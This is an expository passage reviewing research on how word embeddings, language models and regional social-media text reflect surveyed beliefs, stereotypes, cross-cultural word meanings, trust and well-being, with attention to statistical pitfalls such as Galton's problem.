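Surveys can cover many words at once, including words people have no strong feelings about. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 Americans to rate 59 things, such as steak and bluegrass, on 0-to-100 scales running from feminine to masculine, working class to upper class, and white to African American. In each of four embeddings, the researchers built an axis for each scale by averaging several pairs of opposites, such as "man" and "woman" or "rich" and "poor", and measured where the 59 words fell on it.

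The correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, from 0.40 to 0.60 for class, and from 0.17 to 0.70 for race. The 0.17 came from Google's collection of scanned books. Kozlowski and colleagues suspect that the collection's technical and scientific works contain few racial associations. Converting the text to lower case had also left them with fewer word pairs for the race axis.

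The Google News embedding's accuracy on race varied widely by topic. Whenever two first names differed clearly in the survey's race ratings, the embedding put them in the right order. For items of clothing it was right 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers had chosen the names because they strongly predict race in Californian birth records, while survey respondents saw little racial difference between garments.

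Kozlowski and colleagues' 2019 version adds a historical check. In the 1950s, 30 college students rated several hundred common words on 20 scales, such as hard–soft and good–bad. The researchers report that embeddings trained on books from that decade produced similar associations. Authors and college students were both an educated minority in 1950s America, so the agreement is not evidence of what other Americans thought. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore limit their historical claims to a "literary public".

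### Which beliefs embeddings recover well

Joseph and Morgan (2020) studied these differences in accuracy in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* They chose 57 words for kinds of people, such as "judge", "toddler", "nurse" and "thug", and had 247 Americans rate them on 17 dimensions. Three were scales that sociologists often use: good–bad, powerful–powerless and active–inactive. Respondents also rated the usual age and gender of each kind of person and estimated what percentage belonged to each of five racial or ethnic groups. They also rated how strongly each word made them think of seven institutions, including family, politics, medicine and business. Joseph and Morgan added three earlier surveys to make sure that their results did not depend on one list of words.

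They then tried twelve ready-made embeddings, several sets of words for defining each axis and several formulas for placing words on it. Across all combinations, the average correlation between text and survey was 0.32. This is far below most figures from *The Geometry of Culture*, partly because the average includes combinations that work badly.

Accuracy depended more on the dimension than on any choice of method. Embeddings recovered associations with institutions best, and they did better on good–bad and powerful–powerless than on active–inactive. Of age, gender and race, they recovered only gender well. The formula made little difference. No embedding was best on every dimension, since nine of the twelve gave the highest correlation for at least one. However, defining the gender axis with the words from the survey question, instead of "he" and "she", lowered the correlation by about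 0.5.

Some of the success with gender comes from the definitions of the words. The list included "mother", "father", "sister", "brother", "son" and "daughter", and an embedding that places "mother" near "she" reflects the meaning of the word rather than a belief about mothers.

Joseph and Morgan also tested individual beliefs. To check the belief about the age of boys, for example, they took every kind of person whom respondents clearly considered younger or older than boys and counted how often the embedding gave the same order. On average, it got 75% of such comparisons right, where guessing would get 50%. For the three earlier surveys, the figures ranged from 71% to 82%, and the highest was for the gender of 287 occupations, few of which are male or female by definition. These figures are all somewhat optimistic because they come from the method that worked best for each dimension, which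 nobody could have identified without the survey.

Accuracy depended most on how extreme a belief was. For kinds of people near either end of a scale, the order was almost always right, while for those near the middle the results varied widely. Respondents estimated that 42% of thugs and 47% of criminals are Black, the two highest estimates for any kind of person on the list. The embedding ranked both words perfectly on this dimension, but not "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why.

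### Why salience would matter

Joseph and Morgan conclude that embeddings reliably reflect only the most salient beliefs. To measure salience, they had another 402 people match kinds of people with one another. In a typical question, participants chose from four answers who was most likely to be seen with a mother. If people rarely apply a "good" label and a "bad" label to the same person, they must be paying attention to the good–bad scale. The dimensions that mattered most for these choices tended to be the ones on which the survey ratings varied most, and embeddings recovered the ratings on those dimensions most accurately. Across dimensions, the correlation between variation in the ratings and accuracy was 0.91.

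Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose that a word's position in the embedding equals its survey rating plus a random error. The correlation between the two is then

r = σ_rating / √(σ_rating² + σ_error²)

where σ_rating is the standard deviation of the ratings and σ_error that of the errors. In the survey for *The Geometry of Culture*, the standard deviation of the race ratings was 32.5 for first names and 4.7 for clothing. If the typical error were 10 points for both, the correlation would be 0.96 for names and 0.42 for clothing. The embedding would be equally accurate about each word, but there would be much less difference between garments to detect.

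A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that text lacks information about a dimension. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of people with strong racial associations and weak gender associations might have reversed their results for race and gender.

Salience probably also affects the text itself, because a distinction that people use to sort others will influence many of their word choices. That should make the distinction easier to recover, as with the seasons. Institutions are a clear case, since writers who mention a judge also tend to mention courts, lawyers and verdicts. Race is harder to recover than gender, which is puzzling because people categorize one another by race almost as automatically. Pronouns mark gender but not race, which probably explains part of the difference.

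People also tend to agree more about extreme cases. If half of a community's writers describe bankers as good and the other half describe them as bad, an embedding trained on all of their text may place "banker" midway between good and bad, which is nobody's opinion. A survey's average has the same problem, but researchers can see the disagreement in the individual answers.

### Word vectors inside large language models

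Newer models do not seem to have removed these limits. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They examined the table at the start of each model, which assigns every word a vector regardless of context. They compared these vectors with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on 40 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise.

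The comparison covered 301 of the words and 28 of the scales. It left out liberal–conservative, for example, because the ratings varied too much to give a reliable average. Correlations with the survey ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in the Gemma models and were somewhat weaker in Llama and Qwen. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the older studies, which used different words and scales, but there is no sign of a large gain in accuracy. Later parts of the models, which combine words with their context, may contain more information about the survey ratings.

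The vectors reproduced the relations between scales more closely. People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and the same overlaps appeared in the models. The full pattern of correlations between scales in the survey had a correlation of 0.82 with the pattern in a mid-sized Gemma model. Three dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation in the models, and the most important was good versus bad. Removing these overlaps with a mathematical transformation lowered the average agreement with people's ratings by about 20%.

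Specific beliefs about a group are hard to isolate because the vector for "honest" shares much of its direction with those for "good", "kind" and "wise". If the vector for a group's name lies towards "honest", this may show only that people write favourably about the group.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline also tested whether the models use these associations. When they moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel", "kind" became a more likely answer. In the smallest Gemma model, the probability of an answer shifted by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely related scales. The associations can therefore be recovered from a model, and they also influence how it answers questions about a word.

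### Stereotypes across two centuries

Embeddings are most attractive to historians for periods that have no surveys, but their results for those periods are also the hardest to check. In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) used 850 billion words of English-language books published between 1800 and 1999. For each of 14 groups, including Irish, Black, old, fat and rich people, they found which of 14,000 words and which of about 600 personality traits were closest to the group's name in each decade.

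The content of the stereotypes changed quickly, with at least half of the words most closely associated with a group replaced from one decade to the next. But the average valence of the top words (how positive or negative they are) stayed fairly stable. Writers might stop associating a group with one insulting trait and start associating it with another. According to Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*, Charlesworth and others later found a similar mixture of change and persistence in 115 years of books, newspaper articles and web pages.

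Small errors alone would produce some of this contrast. They can easily reorder a ranking of 600 traits, so the top ten will change even if attitudes do not, while the average valence of those ten will hardly move. The stability of the valence is therefore the more secure finding, but it describes attitudes in published books, and we cannot now survey the Americans of 1850 to check what they thought of the Irish.

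Even for gender, embeddings may reveal much less about personality stereotypes than about jobs. Garg and colleagues compared their embeddings for the 1970s and 1990s with surveys from 1977 and 1990, in which people judged whether 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", apply more to men or to women. The embeddings matched the survey judgments clearly better than chance, but in the weaker of the two comparisons they explained only about 10% of the variation.

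### Telling a fact from a belief about it

The correlation of 0.90 for occupations could reflect either the jobs women do or, if Americans have a fairly accurate idea of who works where, the jobs people think women do. The two may also influence each other. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues give the example of a parent who says "get mommy from the kitchen". The sentence describes where one woman is, but a child who hears many like it may conclude that women belong at home.

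Relative measures make it harder to tell whether word associations reflect the facts or people's beliefs. Worldwide, about 52% of women and 75% of men are in the labour force, so words for women can lie closer to "home" than words for men do, even if every writer knows that most women have jobs. Researchers can separate the two explanations only in cases where people's beliefs differ from the facts.

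African American artists in Detroit created techno music in the 1980s, but Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found that their survey respondents considered it fairly white. The embedding also placed techno on the white side, which matched the respondents' view rather than that of music historians.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares online media with census data, which show no systematic age difference between women and men in the American workforce. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles. Nine language models trained on text from the internet also associated women with youth. The gap was widest for well-paid, high-status occupations.

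This is strong evidence that a model can reproduce a stereotype that contradicts the census. The distortion may come from editors and film-makers choosing younger women to photograph and cast, rather than from false beliefs. The pictures would then accurately show who appears in the media, but not who works in an office. The distortion can also spread. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' age-related gender bias. ChatGPT made women younger and less experienced than men when it wrote résumés, and favoured older men when it rated résumés.

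Sometimes an association matches neither the facts nor the beliefs that people report. About half of all people are women. But Bailey and colleagues found that in an embedding trained on 630 billion words from the web, words such as "person", "someone" and "humanity" are closer to words for men than to words for women (effect size 0.47). Words for men were not significantly more frequent in the text. The result held when the researchers removed words like "he" and "man", which writers sometimes use for people of either sex, and when they switched to an embedding trained on biomedical text.

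Psychologists have found some evidence of the same tendency in individuals, who describe more men than women when asked to think of a person. But the embedding differed from the gender stereotypes found in surveys, where people usually assign traits like "brave" to men and traits like "compassionate" to women. In the embedding, words for women were closer to stereotypically female traits than to male ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. A WEAT would not have shown this asymmetry, because it measures only a difference between differences.

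Bailey and colleagues suggest that text may contain a "collective concept", shaped by institutions and traditions, that is more than the sum of what individuals believe. They also offer a simpler explanation, that surveys ask people to compare women with men and so encourage them to divide the traits between the two. Reporting bias could also contribute. If writers mention that someone is a woman mainly when her sex seems relevant, words for women will appear more often in passages about gender, and words for men in passages about everything else. The embedding would then reflect a habit of writing, which neither a census nor a survey of beliefs would measure.

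## Comparisons between countries and languages

Within one country, word associations can be used to rank occupations by their share of women quite accurately. To rank countries, researchers train a separate embedding on each country's or language's text, measure the same association in all of them, and check whether the scores agree with an external measure. This test is harder because there are only a few dozen countries or languages to compare, and their texts differ in many ways besides the societies that produced them, such as language, subject matter and length.

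### Gender gaps and English-language tweets

In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues avoided differences between languages by using only English. They collected public tweets from 100 days in 2018, sorted them by location, and trained embeddings for 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states plus Washington, D.C.). In each embedding, they drew an axis from male to female words and calculated the average position along it of themed word lists, such as "senate", "minister" and "vote" for government. They compared these positions with official statistics on gender gaps.

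In countries where government words lay closer to the female end of the scale, women had more political power, as measured by a World Economic Forum index. The word list explained 28% of the variation in this index between countries (a correlation of 0.53). It explained 25% of the variation in women's share of ministerial posts, but only 3% of the variation in educational attainment. This pattern could arise simply because tweets about a female minister often contain "she".

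Among the US regions, women earned less relative to men where threat words such as "dangerous", "toxic" and "scary" lay closer to female words (R² = 0.51). Friedman and colleagues suggest that men assert dominance where they feel their masculinity is threatened. This explanation is much less direct than the one for government words, and chance probably contributed to the result, since it was the strongest of 45 comparisons in the American data.

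None of the four lists of random words explained more than 9% of the variation in any statistic, so the themed lists seem to carry some information. However, the test reused some of its data. Before each comparison, an algorithm used 20% of the countries or regions to choose which words to keep from a list. The researchers then calculated R² on all the countries or regions, including that 20%, and averaged five such runs. When they used every region to choose the words, R² for threat words and pay rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Reusing only a fifth of the regions should inflate R² less, but R² on entirely new regions would probably be somewhat below 0.51.

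People who tweet in English are also an unusual group in most countries. Friedman and colleagues' *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings* later extended the method to 143 countries and added answers from the World Values Survey. But an embedding of English tweets from Egypt or Brazil still leaves out most of what people there write.

### Career and family in 25 languages

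Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, used each country's main language instead. They measured how strongly embeddings associated men with career and women with family, and compared the results with the IAT scores of about 657,000 people in 39 countries. Speakers of languages with a stronger association tended to show a stronger association on the IAT. The correlation was 0.48 for embeddings trained on Wikipedia and 0.50 for those trained on film and television subtitles. The subtitle embeddings were available for only 20 languages.

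These figures are imprecise because they come from so few languages, and the 95% confidence interval for the Wikipedia result runs from 0.11 to 0.74. The embeddings did not reliably predict what people said when asked directly how strongly they associated career and family with men and women. The IAT was in English, even for people in countries with other languages. Lewis and Lupyan argue that this should have made an effect of people's own language harder to detect.

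Some differences between embeddings come from vocabulary. Languages with more pairs like "waiter" and "waitress" had stronger career–family associations in their text, and their speakers had higher IAT scores (r = 0.57). Such pairs affect word statistics whatever the writer believes. Lewis and Lupyan point out that someone encouraging men to become nurses in Spanish has to mark the nurses' gender, while someone writing in Finnish that nursing is unsuitable for men uses a neutral word for "nurse".

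Grammatical gender, which sorts nouns into classes such as masculine and feminine, made no reliable difference to scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), but it may affect the associations found in text. The British Psychological Society describes a comparison in which embeddings showed more prejudice against women in languages with grammatical gender than in those without, even after controls for gender equality and human development. A ranking of countries by the associations in their text may therefore partly reflect differences in grammar.

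Several causes could also explain these correlations. People may write what they already believe, or they may learn associations from what they read and hear. Lewis told Scientific American, in *How Dozens of Languages Help Build Gender Stereotypes*, that experiments could provide stronger evidence by changing the word patterns people are exposed to and then measuring their stereotypes.

### Stronger stereotypes in richer countries

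Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, found stronger gender stereotypes in the text of richer countries. Many people would expect the opposite, because women in those countries have more education and more legal rights. The study used embeddings for 82 languages from Wikipedia and 75 from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It measured how strongly the embeddings associated men with career, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts.

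Napp assigned each language to the country that contributes most to its Wikipedia and averaged the results from both sources. In the 63 cases with complete data, the strength of the stereotypes had a correlation of 0.54 with national income and 0.67 with individualism, measured by an index from the psychologist Geert Hofstede. On its own, income explained 29% of the variation and individualism 44%. When Napp included both in one model, only individualism remained statistically significant.

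In American web text, for example, the English words "career" and "salary" were much closer to male words, and "wedding" and "children" were much closer to female words. In Bangladeshi web text, the Bengali words in both sets were about equally close to each gender. Across all the languages, most of the pattern came from words for women, which were more closely tied to family than to career in more individualistic countries. Words for men showed no significant change.

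The strength of a language's stereotypes in Wikipedia correlated only moderately with their strength in Common Crawl (0.59 overall and 0.42 for science and the arts). A country's individualism predicted its language's Common Crawl score slightly better (0.66) than the language's Wikipedia score did. Either individualism is closely related to what people write on the web, or it is related to something else about the texts, such as their quantity.

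The quantity of text could matter because embeddings trained on little text are noisier, and noise tends to weaken all associations. Languages of poorer countries might then appear less stereotyped because less of their text is online. Researchers could test this with a contrast unrelated to gender, such as flowers and insects, which should not depend much on national income. Napp did not report that test, but the results held among the largest contributors to Wikipedia and among mostly rich countries, so quantity is less likely to explain everything.

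A later study that didn't use word embeddings also provides some support. According to PsyPost's *Economic development strengthens gender stereotypes on career and family, study finds*, Napp analysed IAT results from 1.5 million people in 111 countries and again found stronger associations in richer countries. These people chose to take the test online, so they may not be typical of their countries.

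### The gender-equality paradox

These findings seem to contradict each other. In the tweets that Friedman and colleagues studied, associations between women and government were a sign of equality. In Napp's data, associations between women and family were stronger in countries that score as more equal on the World Economic Forum's index, although this relationship mostly disappeared after controlling for income or individualism.

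Sociologists distinguish vertical gender differences, which concern who has more power, pay or education, from horizontal ones, which concern the fields women and men go into. Government words mostly capture a vertical difference, while the contrast between mathematics and the arts captures a horizontal one. A country can have many female ministers and few female engineers, and its text could reflect both.

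That distinction explains only part of the conflict. Friedman and colleagues also found that words about the workplace were more associated with women in more equal countries (R² = 0.17), while Napp found that words about career, mathematics and science were more associated with men in richer ones. Tweets may differ from encyclopedias and web pages, and people who tweet in English may differ from others in their country. The algorithm that selected words for the tweet analysis may also have contributed. Applying both measures to the same texts would help separate these explanations.

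Napp's result resembles a broader pattern known as the *gender-equality paradox*. Many studies have found that in richer or more equal countries, women and men differ more in personality, preferences and choice of occupation. For example, *The Gender Gap in the Care Economy Is Larger in Highly Developed Countries* (Meeussen, Van Laar and colleagues, 2026) discusses why men are especially underrepresented in jobs such as nursing and teaching in developed countries.

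One explanation is that women and men have somewhat different innate preferences and act on them more freely when poverty and discrimination constrain them less. The associations in text would then reflect real differences in what people choose. Another explanation is that stereotypes are stronger in rich countries and influence those choices. Breda, Jouini and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gender stereotypes can explain the gender-equality paradox* that one stereotype, that mathematics is not for girls, can account for the whole paradox in that subject. They suggest that development reshapes gender norms instead of eliminating them.

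Individualism might strengthen stereotypes by changing how people explain behaviour. If a woman looks after her children in a country where custom requires it, people can attribute her behaviour to the custom. If she does the same where women are formally free to choose, people are more likely to conclude that women prefer family to work. Napp considers this perhaps the most plausible explanation, but researchers cannot test it with the embeddings, which contain only the resulting associations.

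Social role theory holds that people infer the traits of women and men from the roles they see them in. According to *Gendered Self-Views Across 62 Countries*, the theory predicts that in less equal countries, where power is more divided by sex, women and men should differ more in how they see themselves. Evolutionary theories predict the reverse. But roles can also be highly divided in countries with equal rights, so social role theory's prediction depends on which kind of equality researchers measure.

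In a study published in January 2026, Nater, Miller, Eagly and Sczesny measured roles more directly. They analysed polls of more than 25,000 people, in 22 countries in 1995 and 40 in 2023, according to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*. In every country, most respondents saw men as more ambitious and courageous and women as more affectionate and socially skilled. More people held this view of women where women were more concentrated in care and service jobs. More people saw both sexes as equally competent where more women earned degrees.

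*Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men*, from Northwestern University, found that in countries where women had more political power, people saw women as warmer than men but not as more ambitious. The researchers think this is because female politicians often run departments such as family affairs. A country can therefore have equality at the top of government and still hold strong stereotypes about the characters of women and men.

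The division of labour could also explain why the statistics of both kinds of text track the work that women and men do. Government words move towards "she" when women become ministers, and career and family words move apart when women and men do different jobs. This explanation would fit the close match between embeddings and occupational statistics within the United States. It would not explain why jobs are so divided in rich countries, since either innate preferences or stereotypes could produce the same division and the same text.

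### Differences in the meanings of ordinary words

If texts reflect societies more generally, societies with similar ways of life should also use ordinary words more similarly. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, tested this with 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. For each word, they found the 100 nearest words in one language's embedding, translated them, and measured how well the distances in the first language correlated with those between the translations in the other. They then did the same in the opposite direction and averaged the two correlations.

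The English word "beautiful" is close to "colourful", "love" and "delicate", but the French "beau" is further from the French equivalents of those words. Words for numbers, time and family relationships matched best across languages. Even two embeddings of English, trained on different texts, had an average match of only 0.53, so differences in meaning do not explain all of the mismatch between languages.

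Thompson and colleagues measured culture without using text, by comparing societies on 92 traits, including marriage customs and how people get their food. More similar societies had languages with more similar word meanings, even after controlling for geographic distance and the languages' shared history. The relationship was strongest for words about food and drink (r = 0.29) and undetectable for some other groups of words, such as those about emotion. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36% of the variation in how similar word meanings were between pairs of languages.

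*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) also found that the languages of culturally and geographically closer societies were more alike. In the 35 languages studied, words formed similar clusters, such as foods or body parts, but the relationships between clusters varied much more. For example, words about astronomy may be close to words about religion in one language but not in another. Measures based only on a word's nearest neighbours would miss many of these differences.

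Lewis and colleagues found that concrete words match better across languages than abstract ones, while Thompson and colleagues found no such relationship. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger sample of 10,000 words and to their comparison of distant words as well as near ones.

More recent work raises doubts about how much of the cultural signal is due to culture. Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, compared languages by how strongly they link each word to 13 dimensions, including colour, smell and emotion. They had complete data for 29 languages. In a model that included climate, history, geography and culture, climate had the largest effect (0.28 in standardized units), followed by history (0.22), while culture had no significant effect of its own (0.07).

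However, the effect of culture was 0.22 and significant with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and subtitles. Climate can also influence culture, for example by determining which crops people grow, and in a model that includes both, the estimated effect of culture covers only what climate does not predict. Fu and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that culture doesn't matter, but it shows that a correlation between text and culture can partly reflect the environment.

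Some features of word use hardly differ between societies. In *The 3d Mind Model Characterizes How People Understand Mental States*, Thornton, Wolf and colleagues (2022) studied words for thoughts and feelings in English tweets from 57 countries, web pages in 17 languages and texts from four historical societies. In every case, three dimensions helped explain which thoughts and feelings have similar meanings: whether they are rational or emotional, how much they affect other people, and whether they are positive or negative. A method can therefore find a real pattern in every country's text without revealing any difference between the countries.

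Gabriel Magno and Virgilio Almeida, in *Measuring International Online Human Values with Word Embeddings*, used 1.7 billion tweets from 59 countries to estimate attitudes that the World Values Survey measures. They built 22 measures, on subjects including religion, science and abortion. The highest correlation with the survey was 0.69, and measures related to religion did best. Religion affects what people write about holidays, families and death, so it should show up in how they use many words. But neighbouring countries often share a religion, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 59 independent countries.

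### Related societies as repeated observations

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical study of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton objected that some societies might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source. If so, Tylor had counted the same observation several times. Researchers now call this *Galton's problem*.

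Suppose Danish, Norwegian and Swedish texts all contain an unusual association, and surveys find high generalized trust in all three countries. The association might be related to trust, but the languages descend from one ancestor and the countries share a long history, so an accident in their common past could have produced this combination in all three.

A rough formula shows how much this matters. If n languages come from families of m languages each, and ρx and ρy measure how similar members of a family are on the two variables, the effective number of independent observations is about

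n_effective = n / [1 + (m − 1) ρx ρy]

If 60 languages fall into ten families of six, and languages in the same family have a similarity of 0.9 on both variables, the sample is equivalent to about 12 independent languages (60 / 5.05). A correlation of 0.5 or stronger would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 samples of 60 independent languages, but about once in ten samples of 12.

*The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (2013), a well-known but disputed paper by the economist Keith Chen, argues that marking the future in speech makes it feel more distant, so people save less for it. English speakers usually have to mark the future, as in "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". Chen compared households with similar incomes and families in the same country, and found that speakers of languages like German were about 30% more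 likely to have saved in a given year.

Chen's controls dealt with differences between households and countries, but his analysis treated languages as independent. In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015), Seán Roberts, James Winters and Chen reanalysed the claim, taking into account which languages are related or spoken near one another. The correlation generally weakened. It survived several tests but was no longer significant in the strictest ones, which used data on individuals. They concluded that experiments and case studies would be more useful than further correlations across cultures.

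The studies of gender vary in how well they deal with this problem. Napp's results held after controls for continent and language family. Lewis and Lupyan treated their 25 languages as independent when calculating their correlation of 0.48, though 15 of the languages are Indo-European, including six Germanic and five Romance languages. Friedman and colleagues likewise treated neighbouring countries as independent when calculating their R² values. Pairs of languages are not independent either, since each of Fu and colleagues' 29 languages appears in 28 of their 406 pairs. Their statistical models allowed for language families, and the effect of climate also held under other ways of handling the dependence.

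### Matching languages to countries and words to words

A survey describes a country, but most large collections of text are organized by language. English, Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries. India has many languages, so Lewis and Lupyan warn that their Hindi embedding may represent Indians poorly. Napp also tried averaging the incomes and individualism scores of all the countries that contribute to a language's Wikipedia, and keeping only languages for which one country contributes more than half. The results held, but such methods cannot separate Mexican from Argentine attitudes within a single Spanish embedding.

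Translation creates another problem, because a list of anger words can measure something different in each language. *Beyond English* reports that "anger" in English is mainly related to rage, while its equivalents are closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus and to pride in Austronesian languages.

Translating even simple words can distort a comparison between languages. Napp's lists for men and women include "he", "him" and "his" and their female counterparts, but Bengali pronouns don't distinguish between men and women. A direct translation would put the same pronouns in both lists, where they would cancel out and shrink the measured difference. This could account for part of the contrast between Bangladesh and the United States. Napp's overall results held with a different translation program and with a control for how strongly languages mark gender, which reduces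 this concern but may not remove it for every language.

Researchers can avoid translation by comparing people who write in the same language. Lewis and colleagues compared English essays by 38,500 people who took a language test for non-native speakers. All had answered the same set of questions, but essays by people with the same native language were more alike than essays by people with different ones. This pattern was weaker among better writers but did not disappear.

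Lewis and Lupyan made a similar comparison between British and American English, using 31 IATs on subjects such as rich and poor or tradition and progress. As they had predicted, when an association was stronger in one country's English, it also tended to be stronger among that country's people. The correlation was only about 0.3, and people in the two countries read much of each other's writing. But the word lists needed no translation, and a difference in grammar is unlikely to explain the result.

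## Trust, well-being and prejudice estimated from regional social media

Comparing regions of one country avoids translation and can provide more cases. The United States has thousands of counties, while most international comparisons cover only a few dozen languages. In most of the work so far, researchers chose the words that defined an axis, such as "career" and "family", and then checked the result against a survey. Regional studies often use *supervised learning* instead, in which known survey answers guide the choice of words. Researchers collect writing from people who have taken a survey, use a computer to find which words go with which answers, and apply the resulting formula to text by people who never took the survey.

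### Learning the language of trust from individuals

*Quantifying generalized trust in individuals and counties using language* (Giorgi, Jones and colleagues, 2024) used the Facebook posts of volunteers who had taken a personality questionnaire. Three of the questionnaire's items concern trust: "I believe that others have good intentions", "I trust what people say" and "I suspect hidden motives in others", the last scored in reverse. In a separate sample of 1,041 people, the average of these items correlated at 0.70 with the trust questions in the long-running American General Social Survey. The average therefore comes close to what sociologists mean by generalized trust.

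The researchers described each user by how often they wrote each word or short phrase, whether they had written it at all, and how much they wrote on each of 2,000 topics (clusters of words that tend to occur together). This gives roughly 100,000 numbers per user for fewer than 20,000 users, so an ordinary regression could fit the answers perfectly and then fail on anyone new. To prevent this, the researchers dropped features with no apparent relation to trust, compressed the rest, and used *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights that minimize

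Σ (trust score − predicted score)² + λ Σ (weight)²

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty spreads the predictions over many features instead of letting them depend on a few that happen to fit.

Giorgi and colleagues trained the model on 19,445 users and tested it on 438 others, who had answered ten trust questions instead of three. The correlation between predicted and reported trust was 0.49, or about 24% of the variation. This figure includes a correction for measurement error, which Zamani, Buffone and Schwartz (2018), in *Predicting Human Trustfulness from Facebook Language*, had explained when they introduced the model. Questionnaires and text scores both contain random error, which weakens the correlation between them. Dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, both about 0.70, estimates what the correlation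 would be without that error:

r_corrected = r / √(0.70 × 0.70)

The uncorrected correlation, calculated back from the corrected one, was about 0.35, so the model explained 12% of the variation in the scores people received. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how closely language and trust are related, but anyone who uses the model's output has to accept its errors.

As a baseline, Zamani and colleagues predicted trust only from how positive or negative a user's words were. The corrected correlation was 0.28, so this baseline explained about a third as much variation as the full model. Cheerfulness is therefore only part of what the full model detects.

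Trusting users wrote more about plans, travel and other people's successes, using words such as "excited", "tomorrow", "airport" and "congrats". Distrusting users swore more and wrote more about pain and loneliness. They also used the words "trust", "truth" and "lies" more often, so a researcher who hand-picked "trust" as a sign of trust would have got the direction of the correlation wrong. Reporting bias could explain this, since people who take honesty for granted have little reason to mention it.

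A standard list of social words was barely related to trust, although Giorgi and colleagues had expected trusting people to use more of them. Two words on the list, "people" and "they", were associated with lower trust (a standardized coefficient of −0.10), while the rest had no detectable relationship with it (−0.01). Posts containing either word were more negative than average, as in the complaint "people are so rude". The researchers suggest that distrustful people think more about others as an abstract mass, while trusting people write about particular friends and relatives.

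### From individuals to counties

Giorgi and colleagues then applied the model to 1.64 billion English tweets from 2009 to 2015, each assigned to a county by its coordinates or the location in the user's profile. They kept users with at least 30 tweets and counties with at least 100 such users, which left 2,041 counties. They averaged over users instead of tweets, which prevented a few prolific accounts from dominating a county's score.

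Averaging over a county's users reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. Suppose the individual errors in the model's trust scores have a standard deviation of 0.9. Averaging over 400 users reduces their effect to 0.9 / √400 = 0.045. But if people in the county swear more than equally trusting people elsewhere, and this shifts their scores by 0.2, the county's average will be off by 0.2 however many users it includes. If true trust differed between counties by only 0.1, a map of the scores would mostly reflect differences in swearing. The test on 438 individuals could hardly have detected such errors, because individuals differ from one another much more than counties do.

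Giorgi and colleagues checked their county trust scores against the Gallup–Sharecare Well-Being Index, a telephone survey with 2.2 million responses. They chose questions whose answers they expected to be more positive in trusting counties, and all but two matched this prediction. Both exceptions concerned social life: how many hours people spent socially and whether someone encouraged them to be healthy. The researchers did not have a survey of trust in the same counties, which would have been the obvious measure, and they did not compare the scores with behaviour in trust games.

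Counties with higher trust scores were richer and better educated, and their residents smoked less, lived longer and were more satisfied with their lives. We would expect this of a valid measure of trust, since earlier research had linked trust to many of these outcomes, but we would expect much the same of a measure of prosperity. Giorgi and colleagues also examined the Childhood Opportunity Index, which combines 29 census variables to identify disadvantaged places. Its relationships with the county outcomes were similar but slightly stronger. They see this similarity as a sign that their measure could help guide policy, but we would also see it if the trust scores mainly reflected disadvantage.

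Counties with lower trust scores swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016, which could also reflect distrust, education or both. Generalized trust can be estimated from individuals' posts with modest accuracy, but nobody has yet shown that the county scores measure it.

### Well-being and heart disease

Earlier studies of regional well-being used lists of words with fixed happiness ratings. *The Lexicocalorimeter* summarizes one in which the happiness of tweets correlated strongly with Gallup's well-being index across American cities and states. It also cites a finding that states with more smokers have more tweets about cancer, which suggests that people write more about some health problems where those problems are common.

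Word lists are easy to inspect and need no training data, but a few common words can distort the result, as "people" and "they" did with the list of social words. A supervised model can learn such exceptions, but it will still make mistakes if words have different associations in the new text, as can happen when a model trained on Facebook users is applied to Twitter.

The best-known study of this kind is *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (Eichstaedt et al., 2015). It found more deaths from heart disease in counties where tweets expressed more anger and other negative emotions, and fewer where tweets expressed more positive emotions. Most of the correlations remained significant after controlling for income and education. The researchers used 148 million tweets from 2009 and 2010 and trained a model on some counties to predict mortality in the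 others (Brock, 2018, *Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?*). Its predictions were more accurate than those of similar models based on conventional measures such as income, smoking and obesity.

Eichstaedt and colleagues suggested that a county's tweets reflect the economic, physical and psychological environment its residents share. They did not claim that angry tweeting causes heart attacks. As they wrote, "Obviously the people tweeting are not the people dying," since Twitter users are mostly young.

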